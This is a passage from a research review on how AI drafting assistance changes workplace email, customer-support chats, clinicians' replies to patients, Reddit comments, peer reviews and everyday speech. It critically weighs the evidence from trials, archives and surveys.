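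Managers chose which agents to train and when, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized trial. If they chose agents who were already improving, the comparison would overstate the assistant's effect. The company also ran a small randomized pilot, and productivity rose by a similar amount, but the researchers had no data on its control group and had to compare the pilot agents with everyone else.

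Two later studies assigned AI help at random. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes one by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. A language model rated messages with AI help higher for empathy, information and solutions, with the largest gain in empathy. Customers' mood improved notably when they wanted to cancel a subscription, because the AI helped agents find out why and suggest alternatives. It barely improved when they were complaining again about a problem the agent couldn't fix, such as repeated late deliveries.

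Customers who had first dealt with a chatbot were also suspicious of fast replies. When a human agent with AI help took over and answered very quickly, they thought they were still talking to the bot, even though the agent had chosen to send every message. Slower answers improved their mood.

The other randomized study took place at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen agents an AI assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and drafted a solution. Agents could ignore it, so the researchers estimated both the effect of using it and the smaller average effect of having access to it.

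Customers gave higher ratings to agents who used the assistant, but they were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. The AI seems to have improved how the service felt without resolving more problems. Customers also wrote shorter and simpler messages, sent fewer pictures and more often agreed with a single word. A customer who types "ok" may be satisfied or may have given up explaining. If many had given up, more should have come back, so on average the shorter messages probably don't reflect many unsolved problems.

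The best agents got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back for help. Ni and colleagues think the tool interrupted these agents' routine, because they spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also found a small fall in the quality of the top agents' chats, but those agents still followed the suggestions more closely over time.

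### Drafts for replies to patients

Since 2023, several American health systems have connected GPT-4 to Epic, the record system through which many patients write to their doctors. When a message arrives, the clinician sees an AI draft and can start from it or from a blank reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of such drafts. Only seven took place in working clinics. The other 16 were simulations in which people rated replies to old or invented messages.

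Three of the live pilots measured how often clinicians chose to start from the draft.

| Pilot | Who had the drafts | Drafts | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 119 doctors, nurses and other staff | 21,323 | 12% |
| Afshar and colleagues | 27 doctors | About 7,600 | 17.5% |
| Afshar and colleagues, follow-up | The doctors and 17 nurses | 2,573 | 35.8% |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists | 9,621 | 20% on average |

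Clinicians seldom sent drafts unedited. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI drafts and again found low use, with almost every draft needing edits. The rise to 35.8% shows that use can grow, especially once nurses have the tool. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4, so clinicians might use drafts from newer models more often.

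Every study that compared lengths found that the AI's drafts were longer than clinicians' replies. In a live pilot covering 10,679 replies, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, took as long to reply as before, and sent longer replies. Some doctors valued the drafts for adding empathy, while others found the tone too nice. In the study's examples, doctors kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote the medical advice, which suggests that they let the AI set much of the tone but decide the stance themselves.

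Staff opinions on the tone of drafts in live use are mixed. More than 90% of the nurses surveyed by English and colleagues thought the drafts improved empathy and tone, but clinicians in the pilot by Garcia and colleagues named tone as a barrier to using them. Small and colleagues had 16 doctors rate drafts that the clinicians answering the patients had not seen. The doctors rated the drafts' communication style above that of the clinicians' replies, and the usable drafts as more empathetic.

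In the simulations, raters usually found the AI's replies more empathetic than the clinicians'. Kaur and colleagues, for example, had 49 health professionals judge replies by GPT-3.5 and by doctors, and found the AI's more empathetic and easier to read but no more accurate. Dermatology staff in a study by Reynolds and colleagues, however, rated doctors' replies higher on both empathy and accuracy. The ratings may depend as much on the raters as on the replies, since Guo and colleagues conclude that clinicians often prefer human replies for their empathy while patients are generally receptive to the AI's.

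The AI's advantage may come partly from how little busy clinicians write. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, people were more satisfied with clinicians' replies when these were longer, but the length of the AI's replies made no difference to satisfaction.

Longer replies aren't always welcome, though. Baxter and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 50 upset or angry messages from patients. Its replies were about three times as long as the clinicians', and the researchers warned that they could make an emotional exchange worse. More careful instructions solved some of the problems but not all.

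Hu and colleagues found no study that asked patients for their opinions of AI-drafted replies they had received. The opinions that studies have collected come from clinicians, volunteers and patient advisers, including the Duke panel, whose members were slightly less satisfied with replies that carried an AI label.

### Checking, knowledge and continuing contact

The three settings differ in ways that affect how far their results apply elsewhere.

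| | Office email | Customer support | Replies to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the AI's wording | The sender, if anyone | An agent, often in several chats at once | A clinician, who usually edits it |
| Whether the recipient knows | Rarely for certain | Customers don't see the suggestions, but some suspect a bot | Health systems have no settled practice |
| Whether the relationship continues | Usually with colleagues, less often outside the company | Usually not | Often for years |

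Clinicians checked AI drafts far more carefully than the writers in the experiments, who seldom changed much of a full draft. Clinicians are responsible for what they tell a patient and often know things about the patient that the draft leaves out. Many could also write a one-line answer faster than they could read the draft.

AI drafts probably change ordinary correspondence, such as office email, more than they change patient messages, because fewer people check them. Lazebnik told Harel about a poorly written message from a senior industry colleague, who admitted sending the chatbot's text without looking at it.

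The best evidence on recipients comes from support chats, where the relationship between sender and recipient matters least. The signaling account predicts that trust will fall most between strangers, yet customers became more pleasant. This may be because they could not see that AI had helped, and they wanted a solution more than proof that the agent cared. A patient with a frightening test result may want both from a clinician they will see again.

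Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the AI software failed, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely, which suggests they had learned from it. The researchers didn't measure tone during these failures, so it is unclear whether agents also kept writing in the AI's style.

### Messages that people softened or never sent

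None of these studies measured whether people withheld or softened something they would otherwise have said. The email trial began with what employees had decided to write, so its 16,880 emails don't include objections that people decided not to send. GPT-5 also had instructions to keep the employees' meaning. The positivity score wouldn't reveal a softened objection either, because a cheerful "maybe next month" scores higher than a plain "no".

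In customer support, candor often means telling people that the product can't do what they want. A fall in requests for a manager could mean that agents explained this more tactfully, or that they avoided saying it. Alibaba's count of returning customers is a partial check, because people given false hope would tend to come back. On average, the count didn't rise. But it wouldn't reveal cases where an agent left out an unwelcome fact and the customer never found out.

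The hospital pilots come closest to measuring changes in candor, because they kept both the draft and the final reply. Afshar and colleagues compared the two using edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Deleting "Thank you so much for reaching out!" counts as 35 changes. Deleting "not" and a space from "You do not need to come in" counts as four, though it reverses the advice. The measure shows how much clinicians changed the draft, but not whether they restored a warning it had left out or left out one they had meant to give.

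A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that AI drafts might affect what doctors tell patients. Six cancer specialists answered invented patient messages with and without GPT-4 drafts. The drafts gave more background information than the doctors' own replies but less direct instruction, and the doctors' replies were more alike when they started from drafts. About 7% of the drafts could have caused severe harm or death if a doctor had sent them unedited.

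## Online comments and peer reviews since ChatGPT

Researchers have used public archives of Reddit comments, tweets and some scientific conferences' peer reviews to compare how people wrote before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These archives hold huge numbers of messages that people wrote for their own reasons. But politics and the platforms changed over the same period, and nobody recorded which messages had AI help.

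### Political comments on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They concluded that ChatGPT's release pushed liberals and conservatives further apart while making both sides more civil. That would resemble the result of the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which people's AI-assisted paragraphs seemed both friendlier and more extreme.

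The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, the same kind of subtraction that Brynjolfsson and colleagues made for support agents. Here the comparison is with the forum a year earlier, and each change runs from the three months before the date to the three months after:

effect = (change across 30 November 2022) − (change across 30 November 2021)

The subtraction removes anything that happens every winter, such as a lull over the holidays.

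To measure a comment's political slant, the researchers counted phrases that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. Scores run from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), so "gun violence" lowers a comment's score and "illegal immigrants" raises it. The researchers labelled each person liberal, neutral or conservative by the average slant of their comments between June and the start of December 2021.

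Toxicity is a program's estimate of the share of human raters who would call a comment toxic. Hostility is how close a comment's words are in meaning to the word "hate".

| Measure | Effect on liberals' comments | Effect on conservatives' comments | Standard deviation across comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | −0.0030 (more liberal) | +0.0026 (more conservative) | 0.035 |
| Hostility | −0.0039 | −0.0043 | 0.121 |
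| Toxicity | −0.0022 | −0.0017 | 0.325 |

All of these effects are under a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues call the change in slant substantial because it would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But most comments score at or close to zero, so even a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

### Whether ChatGPT moved the two sides apart

Wang and colleagues checked their result by rerunning the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out six months or a year earlier. They published enough detail to calculate how much people's slant changed at each date.

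| Date | Event | Change in liberals' slant | Change in conservatives' slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| 30 May 2021 | Labelling period begins | −0.0033 | +0.0018 |
| 30 November 2021 | Labelling period ends | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 30 May 2022 | | +0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT's release | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

The two sides moved apart when the labelling period began, came back together when it ended, and barely moved when ChatGPT came out. The −0.0030 effect for liberals is −0.0001 minus 0.0029, so nearly all of it comes from the drift towards the centre in 2021. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is relative to that year and doesn't show the two sides diverging in absolute terms.

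The drift in 2021 is probably regression to the mean. Someone who happened to mention "gas prices" a few times that autumn would be labelled conservative, and those same mentions would make their comments from those months look conservative. Their later comments would return to normal, as would those of people labelled liberal. That return was over long before late 2022, so there was no similar drift then to cancel out the drift in the comparison year.

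This would also explain two patterns that the researchers attributed to AI or to ChatGPT's release. The effect was about four times as large among people who commented less often, whose labels are based on fewer comments and so depend more on chance. It was also concentrated in people with the most extreme labels.

After ChatGPT's release, less frequent commenters' average comment length changed by less than a fifth of a word, and an AI detector scored their comments as slightly more human than before. Wang and colleagues think these commenters changed most because they relied more on AI, but they infer this from the comments becoming longer and more machine-like relative to the year before.

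As a check, the researchers moved ChatGPT's release date back a year, and the method produced effects of +0.0033 for liberals and −0.0030 for conservatives. They took the reversed signs as proof that the forum wasn't already polarising. But a method that produces effects this large before ChatGPT's release can't show that ChatGPT caused one of the same size. Labelling people by their comments from 2019, well before any of the periods compared, would avoid most of the problem.

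### Replies that echo the post

The researchers also looked at who was answering whom, which bears on the prediction that a sycophantic model will side with whatever message a user pastes in. They compared people's replies after ChatGPT's release with the same people's average slant in the three months before. Replies they classed as AI-assisted leaned further towards the post they answered than replies they classed as human. A liberal sounded more liberal than usual when answering a liberal and less liberal than usual when answering a conservative.

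If this is right, AI help strengthens agreement within a party and softens disagreement between parties, so a writer's stance would depend partly on whose post they were answering.

The study's weak point is how Wang and colleagues identified AI help. They used four indicators: a comment's length, its passive verbs, how easily an older language model (GPT-2) could predict its words, and its score from a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. For the analysis of replies, they classed comments as AI-assisted if their detector scores for human authorship were in the lowest 30%.

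The detector rated the average comment as only 29% likely to be human-written, though many of the comments predate ChatGPT. One commenter said they were pasting in ChatGPT's answer, and that comment scored 13%, but half of all comments scored below 17%. Chen and Chen cite estimates that less than 3% of text on Reddit is AI-generated. If those estimates are roughly right for this forum, people wrote at least nine in ten of the comments classed as AI-assisted.

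Wang and colleagues argue that errors on single comments average out over millions of them, but this holds only if the errors are random. They may not be random, because the comments classed as AI-assisted were longer on average, and a longer reply has more room for partisan phrases. A reply to a post about gun violence will probably contain "gun violence" whichever side it takes, so some of the apparent agreement may reflect a shared topic. The slant measure also correlated only weakly with seven other classifiers of political opinion, at about 0.03 at best.

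### Civility

The evidence is better for hostility, which fell by 0.0041 among liberals and 0.0045 among conservatives in the ChatGPT year but hardly changed in 2021. It fell by about the same amount whether people were replying to their own side or the other. Toxicity also fell, but by so little that chance could explain it in the main analysis. There was no clear change in anger, fear, sadness or surprise.

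Hostility also fell in comments the study classed as human, and it fell most among frequent commenters, who showed the fewest signs of using AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms, and that people then wrote more politely. Something similar may have happened in the first smart-reply experiment, where people typed more positive messages when their partner used more smart replies.

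On Reddit, though, the imitation would have had to happen within three months and from a very small number of comments. If 3% of comments had AI help, each would have to be more than one standard deviation less hostile to lower average hostility this much directly, so nearly all of the drop would have to come from people imitating them.

The midterm elections are a simpler explanation for the change in hostility. Americans voted on 8 November 2022, so only the months before ChatGPT's release include the end of a national campaign. The comparison year had no such election. Wang and colleagues tested whether the midterms explained the change in slant, but published no such test for hostility.

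### Tweets about Donald Trump

Sussman and Carter (2025), in *Detecting Effects of AI-Mediated Communication on Language Complexity and Sentiment*, compared 970,919 tweets mentioning Trump from the weeks around the 2020 US election with 20,000 from the same weeks in 2024. Average sentiment rose from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They interpreted this as a sign that AI had spread and was making tweets more positive.

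The researchers didn't estimate which tweets had AI help, and they acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from everything else that changed in four years. Trump lost in 2020 and won in 2024, and both samples run past election day, so the later one probably includes a lot of celebration. By 2024, Twitter also had a new owner and a different mix of users. The two sets of tweets came from different suppliers, who may have selected them differently.

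They also point out that the most complex tweet in 2024 scored far lower for reading difficulty than the most complex one in 2020, which could suggest that AI had standardised people's writing. But the 2024 sample was nearly fifty times smaller, so we would expect it to contain fewer extreme values anyway, and average difficulty hardly changed.

Their small rewriting test shows more about how AI can change a tweet. They asked ChatGPT to improve a tweet that accused Trump of "hate and division". The new version kept the accusation and added a hopeful call for "unity and leadership that puts America first". This made the tweet more positive, but it also added a phrase close to Trump's own slogan, which the tweet's author had not asked for.

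### Peer reviews

Peer reviewers are supposed to tell authors what is wrong with their work, so a loss of candor matters more in a review than in most messages. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. Each paper gets about four reviews, which list strengths, weaknesses and questions and give a score out of 10.

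Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the reviews for the 2026 conference through the detector that his company, Pangram, sells. The share classed as AI-generated depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with another on the reviews of about 600 of the papers. Pangram's classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while the other classed only 5% that way. But Pangram's detected some AI involvement in 56% of the reviews and the other in 66%, so the two differ mainly in how they separate heavily polished reviews from fully AI-drafted ones.

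AI-written reviews gave somewhat higher scores than human ones in a study by Abdulhai and colleagues of 9,000 papers, each with one review classed as human and one classed as AI-written. The abstract reports a gap of a full point, but the averages in the results are 4.43 for AI-written reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a gap of 0.3. Both reviews in a pair cover the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the gap. It could arise if lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI.

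Models that score papers on their own give much higher scores than people do. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), the average score from people was 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and two open models gave 7.9. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, got averages of 7.3 from a GPT model and 6.1 from Claude on a smaller set of papers. Reviewers who submitted AI-written text evidently didn't just copy the model's score. Many probably chose the score themselves, or told the model what they thought of the paper before it wrote anything. That fits the earlier evidence that people keep their stance better when they settle it before the AI starts writing.

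The content of the reviews changed more than the scores did. Abdulhai and colleagues had a language model sort the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviewers were 58% more likely than AI-written reviews to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to discuss its relevance. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention whether a method would work at a larger scale. If a reviewer found a paper confusing and the AI's draft left that out, the authors would not learn this from the review, even if the score was low.

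AI-written reviews also resembled one another more than other reviews did. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews of different papers were in wording and meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Reviews classed as fully AI-generated averaged 0.486 and all others 0.467, a small difference that was consistent across all 21 subject areas. The gap was much bigger when the researchers used AI agents to review 60 of the papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of those papers, while no phrase appeared in the conference's own reviews of even 1% of papers.

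Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted one higher 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. Part of that gap is probably because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores is usually more reliable than a single score.

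However, AI reviews are not necessarily lenient. In 2026, AAAI, another large AI conference, gave authors an official AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, in a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The AI was worse at judging which problems mattered, and its reviews were longer than readers wanted.

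### Reviewers who hide AI help

ICLR (2025) allowed reviewers to use a language model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what it produced. Abdulhai and colleagues write that ICLR forbade AI-written reviews, which would mean that a fifth of reviewers broke the rules. Because the policy was looser than that, the 21% figure doesn't show how many reviewers concealed their use of a language model.

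The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides firmer evidence of concealment. In 2026 it let authors choose between reviewers who could use AI to understand papers and polish reviews, and reviewers who had agreed not to use it at all. The organisers watermarked the papers to catch reviewers who broke that agreement. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 398 reviewers broke it, and that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to them without review, about 2% of all submissions.

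Baumann and colleagues report that about 1% of reviews were flagged. The true number of violations is probably higher, since a watermark in the paper can't catch a reviewer who pastes only their own notes into a chatbot. People who were caught lost a publication, a much heavier penalty than the lower trust ratings in the disclosure experiments.

### AI feedback for reviewers

A year earlier, ICLR had tested a different use of AI in the largest randomized trial of AI help with candid writing. For the trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that privately gave reviewers feedback on their submitted reviews. It flagged vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not rewrite the reviews, and reviewers could ignore the feedback.

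The researchers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews to get feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Revised reviews grew by about 80 words. Across everyone selected for feedback, including people who ignored it, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revisions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. This sample favoured the revisions because it included only reviewers who had taken up most of the suggestions. Among all reviewers, whether or not they took up the suggestions, authors wrote 6% longer replies when their reviewer had been selected for feedback, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer.

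Neither average scores nor acceptance rates differed detectably between the groups (32.3% of papers with feedback were accepted, and 30.8% of those without). The feedback seems to have made criticism more specific without making verdicts kinder or harsher. That is a desirable result for a tool that, like the tone advice in the bicycle-shop experiments, leaves the writing to the person.

An average score can hide a change in how firmly a reviewer makes a single point, though. One reviewer had objected that a paper's theorems depended on "a strong assumption". After feedback asking for more detail, the reviewer credited the authors with explaining when the assumption holds, cited two earlier papers that go beyond it, and called it "an avenue for future work". The new comment gave the authors much more to act on, but the objection was milder. The reviewer may have just thought harder about it.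 The trial didn't measure how often objections became milder after feedback.

It also provides little evidence about tone. Nearly all of the feedback was a request for more specific criticism, and none of the five main types the researchers identified concerned rudeness.

### Speech and writing without AI

One striking claim about Reddit was that people who weren't using AI wrote polite comments, but the study couldn't be sure who was using it. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development avoided this problem by studying speech, since nobody can paste a chatbot's text into an unscripted conversation.

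Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had GPT models edit human-written texts and noted which words the models added most, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They then counted those words in 737,083 hours of podcasts, using software to exclude episodes that sounded scripted. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

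Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, people on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than expected. Of the 36 words that language models favoured most, 28 became more common. Podcasters might have picked the words up from articles or each other, so this doesn't show that using a chatbot changes how a particular person talks.

In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

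Yakura and colleagues point out that people pick up words from human partners to a similar degree. Millions of people now share the same few chatbots, though. But the experiment lasted minutes and covered neutral words for objects, actions and qualities. Nobody has run the same test with a chatbot that hedges or apologises, which would show whether its politeness carries over into what people write alone.

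The evidence from writing is harder to interpret. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati et al., 2025) reports that the range of complexity in people's writing narrowed in scientific preprints, on Reddit and in local news. Rising AI use predicted a narrower range five months later in the preprints, but not in local news. These archives mix AI-written text with everything else, so the range could shrink even if people who wrote alone hadn't changed. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study, told Axios in *AI is changing how we write and speak* that people who don't use AI are also starting to write like it. That may be true, but the podcasts and the picture game are better evidence for it.

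The influence can also reverse. Use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to about 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it because they didn't want to sound like a chatbot. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Axios that he now avoids em dashes for a similar reason.

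## What senders and recipients report: surveys, interviews and cases

Public archives rarely show who had AI help with a message and never show why. The simplest way to find out is to ask people, although they forget, guess and prefer flattering answers. Most people can probably remember whether they asked a chatbot to soften an email last week, but it is much harder for them to judge how their own writing has changed since they started using AI.

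### How often people use AI, and for what

Nearly half of the people in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, in late 2024, had recently used a chatbot for a message of some kind. The most detailed recent figures cover only work messages and come from *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?*, a June 2026 survey of 921 American workers by Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators. Omni Calculator recruited them through Prolific, a platform where people answer questionnaires for pay, and balanced the sample to match census proportions. Even so, paid survey takers are probably more comfortable with new software than the average worker.

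About 65% said they used AI at least a few times a week to write, rewrite or polish work messages, and 30% did so several times a day. When Omni asked how many of every ten work messages they ran through an AI tool before sending, 36% said none, 36% said one or two, and the rest said three or more. Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about two in ten, close to the one-in-five chance of AI use that Zhu and Molnar's readers seemed to assume after being reminded about chatbots.

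The share of people who said they don't use AI depended on the question. Only 13% said they never used it for work communication, but 21% said they didn't use it in answer to a question about relying on it too much, and 27% in answer to a question about what it had changed in their messages. People who use AI once every few months probably count themselves as users in some answers and non-users in others.

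Almost half used AI to write emails (47%) and to fix grammar or translate (46%). Fewer used it to reply to awkward or difficult messages (38%) or to soften or rephrase their tone (37%). Their reasons are harder to establish. Someone who hands a difficult message to a chatbot may dread an argument or just be in a hurry. Women were much more likely than men to use AI for awkward messages (45% against 29%), but about as likely to use it to soften their tone (38% against 36%). So the gap doesn't seem to come from women wanting to sound gentler. They may get more awkward messages, or men may be less willing to admit they want help.

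The survey counted grammar and translation together, so it can't show how many people were writing in a second language. Peter Novak, a communication consultant quoted in *AI Makes Us Sound Better and Communicate Worse* (Barry, 2026), argues that polished messages benefit these writers but replace the nuance they bring from their own background with generic text. This is one consultant's opinion, but it agrees with the autocomplete experiment in which Indian participants' writing became more American.

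### What people notice in their own writing

Omni's headline finding is that one in four workers who use AI for work messages think their messages now sound less like them and more generic. In the full sample, 22% said this, 17% said their messages sounded more like "the real me", 34% noticed no difference, and 25% said they didn't use AI for work messages. Excluding that last group raises the 22% to 29%, so Omni's one in four probably still includes some people who hardly use AI. On the same basis, 23% think AI has made them sound more like themselves, which the headline leaves out. Writers who struggle to put things into words might well feel that way.

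Three in ten said they had caught themselves writing or talking in an "AI style" without using a tool, though only 3% said it happened often. People are poor judges of this. Few players in the picture-guessing game realised that they were picking up the chatbot's vocabulary, so some of the 61% who answered "never" may be wrong. Others may blame AI for changes that have another cause. The most common new habit, at 43%, was writing in shorter, cleaner sentences, which style guides also recommend.

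In Canadian HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'*, Kate Cassidy of Brock University gives a reason to expect AI drafting to have lasting effects on skill. She says that editing a finished text is a different skill from writing one, and that people learn empathy by working out for themselves what a reader needs. She worries most about junior staff, who without AI would learn a workplace's customs by asking colleagues.

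Omni also asked what people had dropped from their work messages since they started using AI. The most common answer was small typos and imperfections, at 40%. Another 14% said "strong opinions or pushback", which is about 19% of those who use AI for their messages. If that is accurate, AI help has made roughly one in five users less candid at work.

The figure deserves caution for two reasons. The option combines stance with disagreement, so someone who now writes "I have some concerns" instead of "this is a terrible idea" could tick it even though they still object. The question also asked only about things people had dropped, so anyone who had become more outspoken with AI help could not report it.

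Managers were more likely than staff without a team to say they had dropped strong opinions (18% against 11%). The gap is partly because a larger share of managers use AI. Among AI users, the figures were about 21% and 17%.

### What people think of coworkers who use AI

Respondents could choose more than one answer to describe what went through their minds when they could tell that a coworker had used AI. Gen Z here means people aged 18 to 29, and Gen X means people aged 46 to 61.

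| Reaction | Everyone | Gen Z | Gen X | Staff without a team | Senior leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They're being efficient and smart | 32% | 26% | 35% | 24% | 43% |
| They didn't care enough to write it themselves | 30% | 44% | 22% | 34% | 22% |
| I trust the message a little less | 27% | 39% | 20% | 29% | 28% |
| I can't tell what they really think | 25% | 37% | 17% | 30% | 19% |

Senior leaders used AI for messages the most, 52% of them several times a day, and were the most likely to approve of it. Staff who don't manage a team, who receive many of those messages, approved least. Similarly, in surveys by Cardon and Coman, people excused AI help in their own email but judged it more harshly in a supervisor's. The Gen Z figures rest on about 175 people, so each could be off by about seven points, but the gap between Gen Z and Gen X is too large to be chance.

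A quarter of workers say AI help leaves them unsure of a colleague's real opinion, the fourth reaction in the table. But in the experiment with JT's text on remote work, readers hardly doubted the writer's belief when AI had only helped with the wording. The workers may be thinking of messages that AI wrote from scratch, since those are the easiest to spot. They are also reporting reactions to messages they suspect involved AI. 81% of Omni's respondents believed they could recognize AI use at least sometimes, but the smart-reply experiment gives reason to doubt that.

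Half of the workers (51%) said they would rather get a slightly messy message that a coworker clearly wrote than a flawless AI-written one, while 25% preferred the AI's. The question specified whether a person or an AI wrote each message, which recipients are rarely told in practice. The Duke patients read actual replies and preferred the AI's, so what people say they want may differ from what they like once they read it.

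More people noticed a change in others than in themselves. Some 57% had felt a coworker's personality disappear from their messages after the coworker started using AI, and 21% missed the old version of that person. Arithmetic alone could produce this gap. If 22% of workers now sound more generic, someone with three coworkers has about a 53% chance of knowing at least one of them (1 − 0.78^3). The gap therefore may not reflect the bias that Purcell and colleagues found, in which people think others use AI far more than they do.

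### Speaking up at work

Organisational psychologists use the term "employee voice" for the suggestions, warnings and objections that staff raise when silence would be safer. It is the closest measure of candor at work in survey research. The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) describes two surveys with opposite results. Changqing He and colleagues surveyed 203 service employees and found that those with more "AI awareness" made fewer suggestions and gave fewer safety warnings, because of job insecurity and a lack of confidence. Lin and He (2024), in *Does artificial intelligence (AI) awareness affect employees in giving a voice*, surveyed 319 hotel employees in four large Chinese cities and found that those with more AI awareness spoke up more.

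Both surveys show how people behave when they think AI may take their job, not what happens when they write messages with it. *How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance* traces the term "AI awareness" to research that defined it as how far employees see AI as replacing jobs and threatening their careers. That definition doesn't include AI use, so a hotel receptionist who has never opened a chatbot can score high. The article's headline therefore claims more than the surveys can support.

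Both results could be right. Someone who fears losing their job to software might avoid drawing attention, or might try to show that they are worth keeping. *Study Findings from University of Malaya Broaden Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News, 2024) reports that in the hotel survey, an interest in learning and close personal ties with a supervisor explained part of the link, which was stronger among employees who felt supported by their organisation. The News International presents the result as if it held only for supported staff who were eager to learn, which is narrower than what Lin and He reported.

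*The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* (2025) comes closer, because it concerns people who rely on AI for their work. In the first of its two experiments, 172 American workers advised an imaginary client on a lemonade business. Half, chosen at random, had an algorithm that showed how changes in sugar, lemon and colour would affect customers and profits. Everyone then wrote an explanation to convince their supervisor. Those with the algorithm felt slightly more powerful in dealing with their supervisor (3.49 versus 3.28 on a five-point scale).

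The second experiment, with 165 Chinese employees, also asked how likely people would be to make suggestions at work. Relying on AI raised that likelihood by only 0.04 points through its effect on their sense of power. Surveys of 218 American and 285 Chinese employees found the same small increase for each extra point of reliance on AI. Among the Americans whose bosses did little coaching, those who relied more on AI felt less powerful. The researchers used self-reports to measure speaking up, and the AI in the experiments supplied information to support people's arguments, not wording. Better evidence may well make workers bolder, but these studies don't show whether better-phrased emails would.

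Auditors are often reluctant to report problems that need following up. *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me* found that they were more likely to speak up when they used a generative AI chatbot, especially if they worked remotely. This is a more direct hint that AI help can make some people more candid, as politeness theory predicts. The chatbot might have helped them phrase the problem, or reassured them that it was real.

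The News International describes a 2026 study by Shiqi Wang and colleagues in which employees were more willing to raise analytical concerns with an algorithmic manager than with a human one, largely because algorithms seemed less political. They were no more willing to raise emotional concerns. The newspaper also cites a study by Enzhu Dong and colleagues of 500 American workers, who spoke up more when their organisation listened but not when the AI was better.

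People also soften their concerns without a chatbot's help. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) studied a global consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes aloud with an AI interviewer. In 44 first sessions, between 20% and 41% of people gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantial concern, depending on the cutoff for a favourable rating. Even in the interviews, employees toned down and limited their complaints, and how guarded they were depended on whether they thought the process was legitimate. Favourable ratings can therefore hide a good deal of dissatisfaction, which is a reason to be careful with every survey in this section.

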